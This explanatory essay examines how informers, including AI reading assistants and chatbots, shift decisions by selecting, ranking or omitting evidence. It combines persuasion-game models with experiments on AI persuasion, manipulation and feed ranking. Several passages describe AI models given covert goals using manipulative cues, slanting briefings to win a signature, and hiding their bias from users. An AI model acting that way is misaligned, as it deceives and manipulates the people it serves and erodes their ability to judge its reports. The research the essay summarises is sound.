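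In the simplest case, the evaluator sees one score for a plan that is either good or bad. Suppose good plans score one point higher on average, the noise has a standard deviation of one point, and she always sets her bar so that she approves 31% of bad plans. If the noise follows a bell curve, she rejects 31% of good plans when shown a random score, but only 9% when shown the best of ten. If the noise is exponential, with a long upper tail of lucky scores, she rejects 16% of good plans when shown a random score and 35% when shown the best of ten.

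The best of ten draws from a bell curve is usually high, but these top scores bunch together, so the evaluator can correct for the selection by raising the score she requires. With exponential noise, the top scores spread out, and no change in the required score corrects for that. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that with bell-curve noise the evaluator approaches complete information as the pool of draws grows without limit.

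When each finding is simply favourable or unfavourable, the result is close to the bad case, because the best three of ten are nearly always all favourable. A reader who approves a plan whenever it seems more likely good than bad is right 73% of the time if she sees all ten findings, 65% if she sees three at random, and 58% if she sees three that the informer picked. A minister might therefore do better to ask for graded evidence than for a list of successes, for example the actual profit at each of the company's ports.

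All of this assumes that she knows *k*. An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten scores for a single random score, and leaves her bar unchanged, approves 97.5% of bad plans in the bell-curve case. Real evaluators seem to find the correction difficult. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested an earlier version of this model in the laboratory. Participants playing researchers selected much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed from it significantly.

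### The prosecutor and the judge

An informer who chooses which evidence will exist can do better still, even against someone who knows exactly what he is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and what to ask the experts, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

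In an example with 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit them all without an investigation and convict the 30 guilty ones after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones (a probability of 3/7), and clears the other 40.

The investigation's result points to guilt for 60 of every 100 defendants, and half of those 60 are guilty. A 50% chance of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She does this knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

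He can't get more than 60 convictions. At least half of any group the judge convicts must be guilty, so she will convict at most 30 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones. In general, the judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to what she believed at the start. Here she ends up believing the chance of guilt is 0% in 40% of cases and 50% in the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit that rationality imposes, and that an informer who is free to design the evidence can produce any spread of beliefs with the right average.

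The best conviction rate he can get is therefore the judge's starting belief in guilt divided by the certainty she requires, up to 100%. If she required 90% certainty, he could convict only 33 of the 100. A high bar is a real defence, though it wouldn't suit every decision.

The investigation neither helps nor harms the judge. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases. With the prosecutor's investigation, she is still right in 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time. Two features of this result hold fairly generally. When the judge does what the informer least wants, she is certain she's right. When she does what he wants, she is usually indifferent between her options, because he gains nothing from evidence stronger than he needs to persuade her.

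In the port case, this is the choice of what to search for. An AI that wanted the lease signed would run the searches likely to make the minister just confident enough to sign, and then stop. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an informer using the best design never wants to look further, whatever he has found.

### Whether a deployed AI is committed to a rule

The prosecutor's success depends on what economists call commitment. He fixes the investigation in advance, the judge knows what he chose, and he can't distort or conceal the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this assumption is a fair approximation where the law compels disclosure, where a school publishes a coarse grading policy, or where researchers must register a drug trial before enrolling patients.

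A deployed AI meets part of the assumption almost automatically. Its weights and standing instructions stay the same from file to file until someone changes them, and together they determine how likely it is to produce each possible briefing from a given file. Whoever trained and instructed it therefore chose a rule before seeing the minister's file, much as the school chooses how to grade before seeing the pupils.

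She must also know the rule, and usually she won't. She would need the instructions, some assurance that the supplier hadn't quietly swapped in a new version, and evidence of how the system treats files like hers. A supplier could provide these by publishing the instructions, freezing the version and letting auditors run the system on thousands of files whose contents they know.

A weaker form of the assumption may be more practical. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their results still hold when the informer can hide what he finds, if the decision-maker can check what he does show and knows which investigation he chose. Hiding then fails for the same reason as in the apple example. This suggests logging every search an AI runs and letting the minister see the log. If it lists a search for labour disputes and the briefing contains no result from that search, she can draw her own conclusion.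 The AI could still choose slanted searches, but she would see which ones it ran.

Commitment isn't reassuring in itself, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the informer's gain under commitment is an upper limit on his gain in any other form of communication. The limit applies only to the audience Kamenica (2019) describes, people who understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally. With a credulous reader, the informer can exceed it. In the example of the ten findings, if the minister starts at 50% and signs only when she is at least 70% sure that the plan is good, a rational minister would sign at most 50 ÷ 70, or 71%, of the time, even if the informer designed the evidence himself. A minister who takes the three findings for a random sample becomes 77% sure and signs whenever the informer has three favorable findings to show, which is 91% of the time.

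### Advice that nobody can check

So far the informer has had documents to show, but often he only gives advice that the decision-maker can't check. Economists call this cheap talk. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe it, the informer can send any message at no cost, whatever he knows.

Suppose the right length for the port lease is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 years. An adviser knows the right length but always prefers a lease 4 years longer. If the minister believed exact figures, the adviser would say 20 when the right length was 16. The minister would learn to subtract 4, the adviser would learn to add more, and the figures would become meaningless.

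Vague advice can still be credible. Suppose he says only "short" or "long", and she takes "short" to mean 0 to 12 years and "long" to mean 12 to 40. She picks the middle of the range, 6 or 26 years. If the right length is exactly 12, he wants 16, which is 10 years from either choice, so he has no preference between the two words. Below 12 he prefers "short" and above 12 he prefers "long", so he tells the truth. With a bias of 4 years, he can credibly distinguish at most two ranges, and with a bias of 10 years or more, she can learn nothing from what he says.

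So as an adviser's known bias grows, his unverifiable advice first becomes less precise and then worthless, which hurts both sides. He would often be better off if he could prove what he knows. An AI that gives the minister only a recommendation is in the same position. If it attaches documents that she can open, she can at least check what she sees, as in the apple and audit examples. The same model can therefore deserve quite different degrees of trust depending on whether it supplies its sources.

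### Adding a second informer

The obvious remedy is to hear the other side. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's 1986 work on competing informers is most associated with the idea that rivalry can protect even a credulous decision-maker. This requires that whenever she might reach a false conclusion, some informed party would prefer her to reach the true one and can prove it. If the rival port down the coast also had the engineers' report, it would publish a 1 or a 2 and the company would publish a 4 or a 5, so the minister wouldn't need to interpret anyone's silence.

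A second, opposing informer helps less when the reader can take in only a few findings. In the example with ten findings, suppose the second informer shows her three unfavourable ones. Whether the plan is good or bad, there is an 82% chance that between three and seven of the ten are favourable, in which case both informers can show three. She then sees three findings on each side and stays at 50%. That is the right belief given what she has seen, and much better than the 77% that a credulous reader reaches after hearing one side, but she has learned nothing about the plan. She learns much only when one informer can't find three. If it is the second informer who can't, the chance that the plan is good rises to 93%. In this example, the second informer corrects the slant but doesn't improve a careful reader's decisions. If she approves whatever seems more likely good than bad, she is right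 58% of the time with either one informer or two.

Adding informers can leave a decision-maker with less information than a single informer would have given her. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that this can happen when disclosure is costly, because each informer then reveals less if he expects others to reveal more. When concealment is costly instead, each reveals more if he expects others to.

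The minister could ask two AI systems to brief her on opposite sides, in the hope that each would expose what the other left out. Proposals for debate between AIs rely on a similar hope. But two assistants from the same supplier, or trained in much the same way, may share a slant, and then neither has an incentive to expose the other's omissions.

### What the models leave out

Milgrom's cap on the number of findings represents limited attention, but treats it as fixed and known. In practice the decision-maker partly controls it. If the minister asks for five favourable findings out of ten and gets them, she should be 69% sure that the plan is good, compared with 54% for three and barely over 50% for one. Asking for more findings is therefore an easy way to make cherry-picking harder. The informer also has some control over her attention, because he can pad a briefing until she reads only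 the first page, or put the auditor's letter where a tired reader is likely to have stopped, but none of these models includes the order of pages.

They also assume that she knows what the informer wants, which is a strong assumption when the informer is an AI. Suppose she thinks her assistant is equally likely to be neutral, showing a random three of the ten findings, or slanted, showing three favourable ones whenever it can. Seeing three favourable findings should then leave her 57% confident, not 77%. It should also raise her suspicion that the assistant is slanted from 50% to 87%, because a neutral assistant would rarely show three favourable findings. Even if her initial suspicion were only 10%, she should end up only 68% confident.

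A slanted assistant would do better to include one mild criticism. If the minister expects such an assistant to show only good news, she will think a report with two favourable findings and one unfavourable one comes from a neutral assistant. Her estimate will then be 60%, compared with 57% if every finding were favourable. Once she expects this tactic too, its advantage shrinks, but she can no longer treat bad news as proof of balance.

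Finally, the prosecutor knows the judge's bar exactly, and his plan can fail without that knowledge. If he raises her certainty to 50% but she requires 60%, he convicts nobody. Had he known, he could have convicted half the defendants. A human lobbyist who meets a minister twice a year has to guess her bar, but an AI system that briefs her every day, or briefs thousands of people like her, can estimate it from what they do.

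A technique for learning when to show people information already exists in a benign form. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when to show people extra information, such as another model's prediction, before they classify a case. The system learns from records of decisions made with and without that information. For each case, it estimates how much the information would reduce the chance of error and shows it only if the expected improvement is large enough, within a limit on how often it may do so. In two user studies, people performed better or about the same, depending on the task, when the system chose what to show than when they chose for themselves.

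The system is designed to help people make fewer mistakes. An operator could make signed leases the goal instead and keep most of the method. The system would then favour whatever information made a signature more likely. To do this, it would need only a record of what people saw and what they then did, not a theory of the minister's beliefs or any concept of persuasion.

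## Experiments in which an AI argues with people

In most large experiments on AI persuasion, a chatbot promotes a position in a text conversation lasting a few minutes. The AI in the port case only chooses documents, but these chatbots also depend heavily on choosing which facts to present.

In the usual experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with the AI, and rate it again. Researchers compare their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat. If the averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or a fifth of people by 50, so this doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

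### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It compared the effects of several changes to the model or its instructions.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
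| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Training open models to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.3 |
| The same training for leading companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power holds among models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way, but they found no reliable relationship between computing power and persuasiveness among models that companies had finished by their own methods. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, seems to matter more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version of about the same size.

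To make a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the listener's view. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore wouldn't stop someone with a modest budget from getting persuasive AI. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference.

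Personalisation never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers used. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, and none for interaction. The latter finding conflicts with the first row of the table. Hackenburg and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight because their experiment was so large.

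The number of factual claims explained much of the rest. Chatbots that told stories or appealed to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those that presented a lot of evidence. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation between their experimental conditions.

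Many of the extra claims were wrong. Across the experiment, 81% of claims were mostly accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every persuasive advantage would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Such chatbots made 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate.

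Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that tries to give many facts starts to run out of accurate ones.

The accuracy scores can't show whether a conversation was fair, because the checkers rated each claim separately. A chatbot that made 22 true claims for one side and none for the other would get a perfect score. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

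### Voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The AI was told to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its case to the voter's stated preferences.

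Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which they think shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. A warmer rating of a candidate isn't the same as a vote, though. The effect reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the subject was a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

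The chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, across countries and models, even though they were told to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what a model has learned.

According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In the economic models, readers should learn almost nothing from a few favourable facts if they know that the informer has a side to promote and an enormous number of facts to choose from. These voters' support still shifted, and some of that shift may have been reasonable, since voters who have never read a candidate's policies do learn something by hearing them. But voters moved towards Harris or Trump depending on which chatbot they happened to get, so the choice of facts also affected them.

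### AI against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot might beat an advertisement and still be worse than a good human advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with expert humans. The 6,923 listeners didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy issues. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

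| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
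| 43 of the same debaters, coached | 8 more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After using it, they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

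The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

So the AI won mainly by saying more, and the experiment gave human persuaders little chance to do the same. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the listener had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these rules, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, may have slowed people down. A campaigner with ready-made answers might do better. The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and the AI's advantage may not hold against a friend or a family doctor.

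Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners who can't detect a false claim in front of them have even less chance of noticing that something was left out.

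### From opinions to actions

The fourth experiment compared how well human canvassers and the model Claude Opus 4.6 raised money for the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £820,000 for the charity. After a text chat with a canvasser or the model, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more.

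The stake was small, only a pound that the listener had just earned from a survey. The canvassers also had to type, though they presumably do most of their work by talking. Still, the listeners gave up real money, which is better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The participants were 14,779 UK adults. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

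Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation, across versions of the chatbot, between changing opinions and getting signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get a signature, adding 16.2 points. Combining all the approaches, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act, added 23.7 points.

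That result doesn't show that beliefs have no effect on what people do. The second experiment compared only eight approaches, and all of them were fairly good at getting signatures, so there was little variation to explain. A more useful finding is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already had. This means an AI can get someone to act without changing her mind. A minister who already leans towards the port lease might need only a push to sign it today, and a test of opinions would not detect that influence.

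### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

None of these trials measured how often the AI used manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues measured both that and how effective the AI was, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, and they are the basis for the manipulation results that Google published for its model Gemini 3 Pro.

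People in the control group read information cards. Everyone else chatted with the model for at least five rounds, under one of two sets of hidden instructions. In the explicit condition, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to use particular manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, it had a covert goal but was not told to use those cues, and it was told not to deceive people or invent information. The non-explicit condition resembles the port assistant with its standing instruction to "promote foreign investment".

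The researchers recorded whether people moved further towards a view they already held or switched to the other side. They then offered participants a chance to act, such as by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and a chance to commit money. In the policy studies, people could give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could invest a bonus in the strategy they had just chosen, and in the health studies, they could trade a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

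The percentages below follow from the published counts. "Switched" covers only people who had started on the side the AI or the cards opposed.

| Outcome | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
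| Health: paid for the trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In finance, the chatbot clearly beat the cards on both measures. In policy, it changed more minds, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, it changed more minds than the cards only when it was told to manipulate, and it had no clear effect on spending. When it had only a covert goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening views that people already held about the supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on medical subjects may have made it dull, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards, written as reviews by other users, may also have been unusually convincing.

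Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that looks harmless in one country might not be in another.

### Manipulative cues and success

The researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, chosen with help from outside experts. The definitions are fairly strict. For example, a warning counts as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. In the policy studies, the only ones they scored, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when it was told to manipulate. When it was given only the covert goal, 8.8% did, so the model sometimes manipulated without being told to.

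These figures come from another language model used as a judge. Its ratings matched those of experts on about 95% of clear examples, but matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones, where the raters also had trouble agreeing with each other. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, but the exact numbers are less certain.

Using more than three times as many cues made little difference to the results. In the policy studies, the two chatbots didn't differ significantly on any outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are correlations, and cause and effect may be reversed, because a model might appeal to guilt when it is already losing the argument.

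The cards were one-sided in every domain (in finance and health, three praised one option and three criticised the other), and omission isn't one of the eight cues. The experiment therefore measures what conversation adds to the effect of selection. Measuring the effect of selection alone would require experiments that vary what people see. Almost a third of the people who began on the opposite side of a policy had switched after reading six short cards, but no group read balanced cards, so it's unclear how much of this was due to the slant.

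One survey question is more directly relevant to selection. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective". In the policy studies, the chatbot with a covert goal and the one with orders to manipulate both argued for one side throughout, but participants on average rated them fairly balanced, at 3.7 and 3.5 respectively.

### When another model plays the target

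Testing people is slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically expose them to the worst a model can do. Some tests therefore use a second language model in place of a person. Akbulut and colleagues did this alongside their human studies, telling the second model to play a participant with a set level of knowledge and stubbornness.

The persuader used manipulative cues far more often on these simulated people than on real ones. The share of replies with a cue was 64.5%, compared with 30.3% for real people, when the model was told to manipulate, and 22.3%, compared with 8.8%, when it was given only the goal. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no human would read the replies, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

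Simulations are still useful for measuring propensity, because a developer can run thousands of conversations before a release and see what the model tries. They are much weaker evidence of efficacy. If a simulated voter gives in, that may only show how the model playing the voter interprets an instruction to be "low resistance". Likewise, the success rate in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's test with a simulated voter measures how often an AI persuades another model, so it doesn't show what share of people an AI can sway.

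### Whether the effects last

A survey taken minutes after a conversation is weak evidence of what someone will believe next year, and the effects do fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. About a third remained in Lin and colleagues' experiment, according to Vargiu and Nai.

Most of the AI's effect had faded by the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners from their contests with human experts, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the charity listeners a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers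 had any detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. In the policy experiments, though, people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to answer the follow-up as people who had talked to a human.

Any lasting effect is good evidence that the original shifts weren't fake. If participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, there would be little reason for the difference to last for months. But 1.9 points is still a small effect.

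An AI can also talk to the same person again. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, or people might get bored and stop listening. These experiments didn't test which happens, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future research.

The best reply to the objection that persuasion fades is that it only has to last until the decision is made. A change of opinion that lasts a week can affect an election held within that week, and the minister needs to believe in the lease only until she signs it. Fading is a stronger objection to claims that chatbots will permanently change public opinion.

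### Whether anyone would listen

The participants in these experiments were paid to take part. Outside a survey, people would have to be willing to spend 14 minutes discussing a subject like rail policy with an AI, while friends, newspapers and the other side's chatbots compete for their attention. All three teams led by Hackenburg raise this problem. The 2026 study of expert persuaders adds that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

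Suppose a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 13 points, but only one voter in fifty agrees to talk. The average shift across all voters is then about a quarter of a point. If the campaign takes place ten months before the vote and only 2 of the 13 points last until then, the average falls to 0.04 points, and even a dull advertisement that every voter sees could easily have a larger effect.

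Some evidence suggests that people will keep talking to an AI once they start. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. However, they had already come to a website to do paid tasks, so this shows only that they found the conversations tolerable.

A stronger answer is that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't have to attract an audience. Most of those conversations aren't attempts to persuade, and the danger depends on someone making the chatbot favor a side, or on its having come to favor one in training.

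Users might then notice, and discount what it tells them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. This partly protects users from an openly partisan chatbot, but it gives an operator a reason to hide the bias. The ratings for balance in Google DeepMind's experiment suggest that hiding it may not be difficult.

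The shortage of listeners matters least for an informer, because the minister opens her reading assistant every morning and wants to know what it has found. She may be harder to persuade than a survey participant, since she knows the subject and has civil servants to ask. In the contests with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

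## Experiments in which the AI only selects, ranks or leaves out

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments chose which facts to present, but they also argued and answered objections. A search engine or social media feed only shows some items prominently and puts others where few people will look, which is much closer to what the minister's reading assistant does.

### Search rankings

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on the "search engine manipulation effect". They asked participants to look up unfamiliar election candidates and form an opinion, and they controlled the order of the search results. Biased rankings could shift voting preferences by 20% or more, as summarized in *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017). The percentage is relative to a candidate's initial support, so a 20% shift would take a candidate from 50 supporters among 100 participants to 60.

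*Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results* (Bonart and Schaer, 2018) mentions that critics think the effect sizes are exaggerated. The participants were probably about as easy to sway as voters can be, since they knew nothing about the candidates and had only one source of information. Most voters in a national election have already heard a good deal about the candidates. The minister is somewhere in between, because she has views about ports but knows as little about the contents of 1,000 unread documents as the participants knew about the candidates.

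Later work includes a close replication, which tested whether biased results can change opinions on any subject, and a paper on a "multiple exposure effect", the claim that repeated exposure to similarly biased material causes increasingly large shifts in opinion. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites both. If that claim is right, the effect of repetition matters more than the size of any single shift for an assistant that someone uses every day.

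*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports an experiment on how the order of search results affects opinions. Participants stated an opinion, used a search engine that returned up to ten results, and stated their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them either the most or the least biased order, as measured by a score called Duo. The score helped predict how far opinions moved only when people clicked through to an article. In those cases, R² (the share of variation that a statistical model accounts for) was above 0.48.

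People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more curious or more open to persuasion from the start, and random assignment doesn't rule that out. But the result fits the simplest explanation, that a ranking changes minds by changing what people read.

AI search engines give written answers, so someone who asks one about the port lease reads the selected material without clicking a link, and a source left out of the answer may not even appear as a link further down. A slanted answer might therefore influence more people than a slanted list of links, although a paragraph might influence each reader less than a whole article would. Experiments with ranked links can't settle this, and neither can Google DeepMind's study, because it gave people one-sided cards and had no group that read balanced ones. To test it, researchers would have to compare a list of links, a balanced summary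 and a slanted summary of the same sources.

### Reordered feeds on X

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans let a browser extension rearrange their feeds on X in an experiment that lasted ten days for each of them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. They treated a post as polarising if it expressed at least four. The extension changed nothing for three days, then spent a week pushing polarising posts far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an ordinary feed.

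Pushing posts down changed only their ranking, because anyone who scrolled far enough could still see them. To add posts, the researchers had to use ones from other participants' feeds. The results below are differences from the comparison groups, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
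| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement, while scrolling | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Three years sounds larger than two degrees on a 100-degree thermometer because the comparison implies a long-term trend of only about 0.7 degrees a year. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree change runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

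The effects on emotions had disappeared by the time of the post-experiment survey. The treatments didn't significantly change how much people used X or how often they shared and liked posts, so a platform could probably make such a change without losing much business. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

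The experiment took place a few months before a presidential election, and the participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and saw a fair amount of politics there. Effects might be smaller among people who see little politics. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so it's unclear how long the warmth or coldness lasted.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

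In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand.

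This produced two experiments, which measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among people who began with the chronological feed and of switching it off among the rest. The figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
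| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Didn't have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) Neither experiment changed people's wellbeing, which party they identified with, or how they felt about the two parties.

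The algorithm changed the sources of posts more than their political leaning. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

Switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not, and Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, some users followed those activists, and the activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. Among people who had switched to the algorithm, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than among people who had never switched. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no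 political effects when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. By then, the algorithm could already have changed which accounts people followed.

This explanation isn't certain. Only about 1,200 participants had chosen the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they see. Most participants self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. The results apply to one platform in 2023, and the company could alter its algorithm at any time.

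Hostility between parties changed in Piccardi and colleagues' X experiment but not in this one. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts, while X's algorithm changed many things at once and also added entertainment. This suggests that an informer can shift a particular attitude by aiming its selection at it, even when a general change in the mix of content wouldn't.

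The result on switching off matters for the minister too. Suppose her assistant has spent months introducing her to analysts who favour foreign investment. If an auditor discovers the slant and the supplier fixes it, she may keep reading those analysts.

### Writing assistants that suggest one side

A writing assistant composes sentences, so it does more than select. But it doesn't argue with the user; it chooses which continuation of her sentence she can accept with one keystroke.

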